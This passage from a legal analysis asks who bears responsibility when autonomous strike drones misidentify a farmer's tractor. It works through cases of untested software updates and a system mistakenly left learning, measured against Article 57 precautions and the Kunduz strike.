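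**She was not told but could have asked.** The test results are in the ministry's files and the operator has a copy, but nobody mentions them and she does not ask whether anything has changed. This case is the closest of the four to Kunduz, where the no-strike list was available by radio. She has probably failed to take a feasible precaution, more clearly on the Belgian reading of "feasible" than on the Austrian. Her superiors could discipline her, but an ICC conviction would be unlikely because she neither intended the farmer's death nor knew it would happen.

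The state has failed here through both the commander and the officials who kept the results to themselves. Punishing only her would leave the next commander just as badly informed. If she did not ask because she expected an unwelcome answer, her case is closer to the first case. The change record and message log could help show what she had reason to suspect.

**She could not have known.** The supplier has installed the new version without changing the version number. She asks about updates, and the operator honestly answers that there have been none. She has made a reasonable effort and is not responsible for the error. If the ministry had no way to detect an unannounced update, or approved the version without testing it on tractors, only the state is responsible for the failure.

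It is also possible that no one broke the law. Suppose the ministry tested the version thoroughly, including on tractors, and the fault appears only with a rare kind of trailer that nobody could reasonably have thought to test. The farmer's death would then be a mistake that happened despite all feasible precautions, which does not breach Article 57. The state could still pay compensation. The United States made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families after Kunduz.

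The commander is protected by not knowing about the fault only until evidence of it reaches her. If the first drone sends back a picture of a burning tractor, she must suspend the attack while somebody finds out why. At Kunduz, 19 minutes passed between MSF's first call and the moment the firing stopped, which shows why a crew needs a quick way to receive such a warning and stop.

**The commander is wrongly told that the system is frozen.** A technician forgets to switch off learning after an exercise, and the ministry's handover note describes the drones as frozen. During a week of missions, the software learns to mark tractors that the tested version would have ignored. The commander relied on the state for a fact she had no ordinary way to check, so only the state is responsible for the false information. If the technician lied, knowing that the drones would kill civilians, the technician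 could be criminally responsible even though somebody else gave the order.

The answer changes if the commander has signs that the note is wrong. Such signs include two drones with the same version and settings giving the same picture very different scores, or one drone's score for a picture changing from one day to the next. Before each mission, a crew could run a shortened form of the nightly comparison test on 50 stored pictures. This would usually reveal that something had changed, but not whether the change was dangerous. If the ministry had supplied such a test and the commander had launched without running it, she could no longer say that she had no way of finding out.
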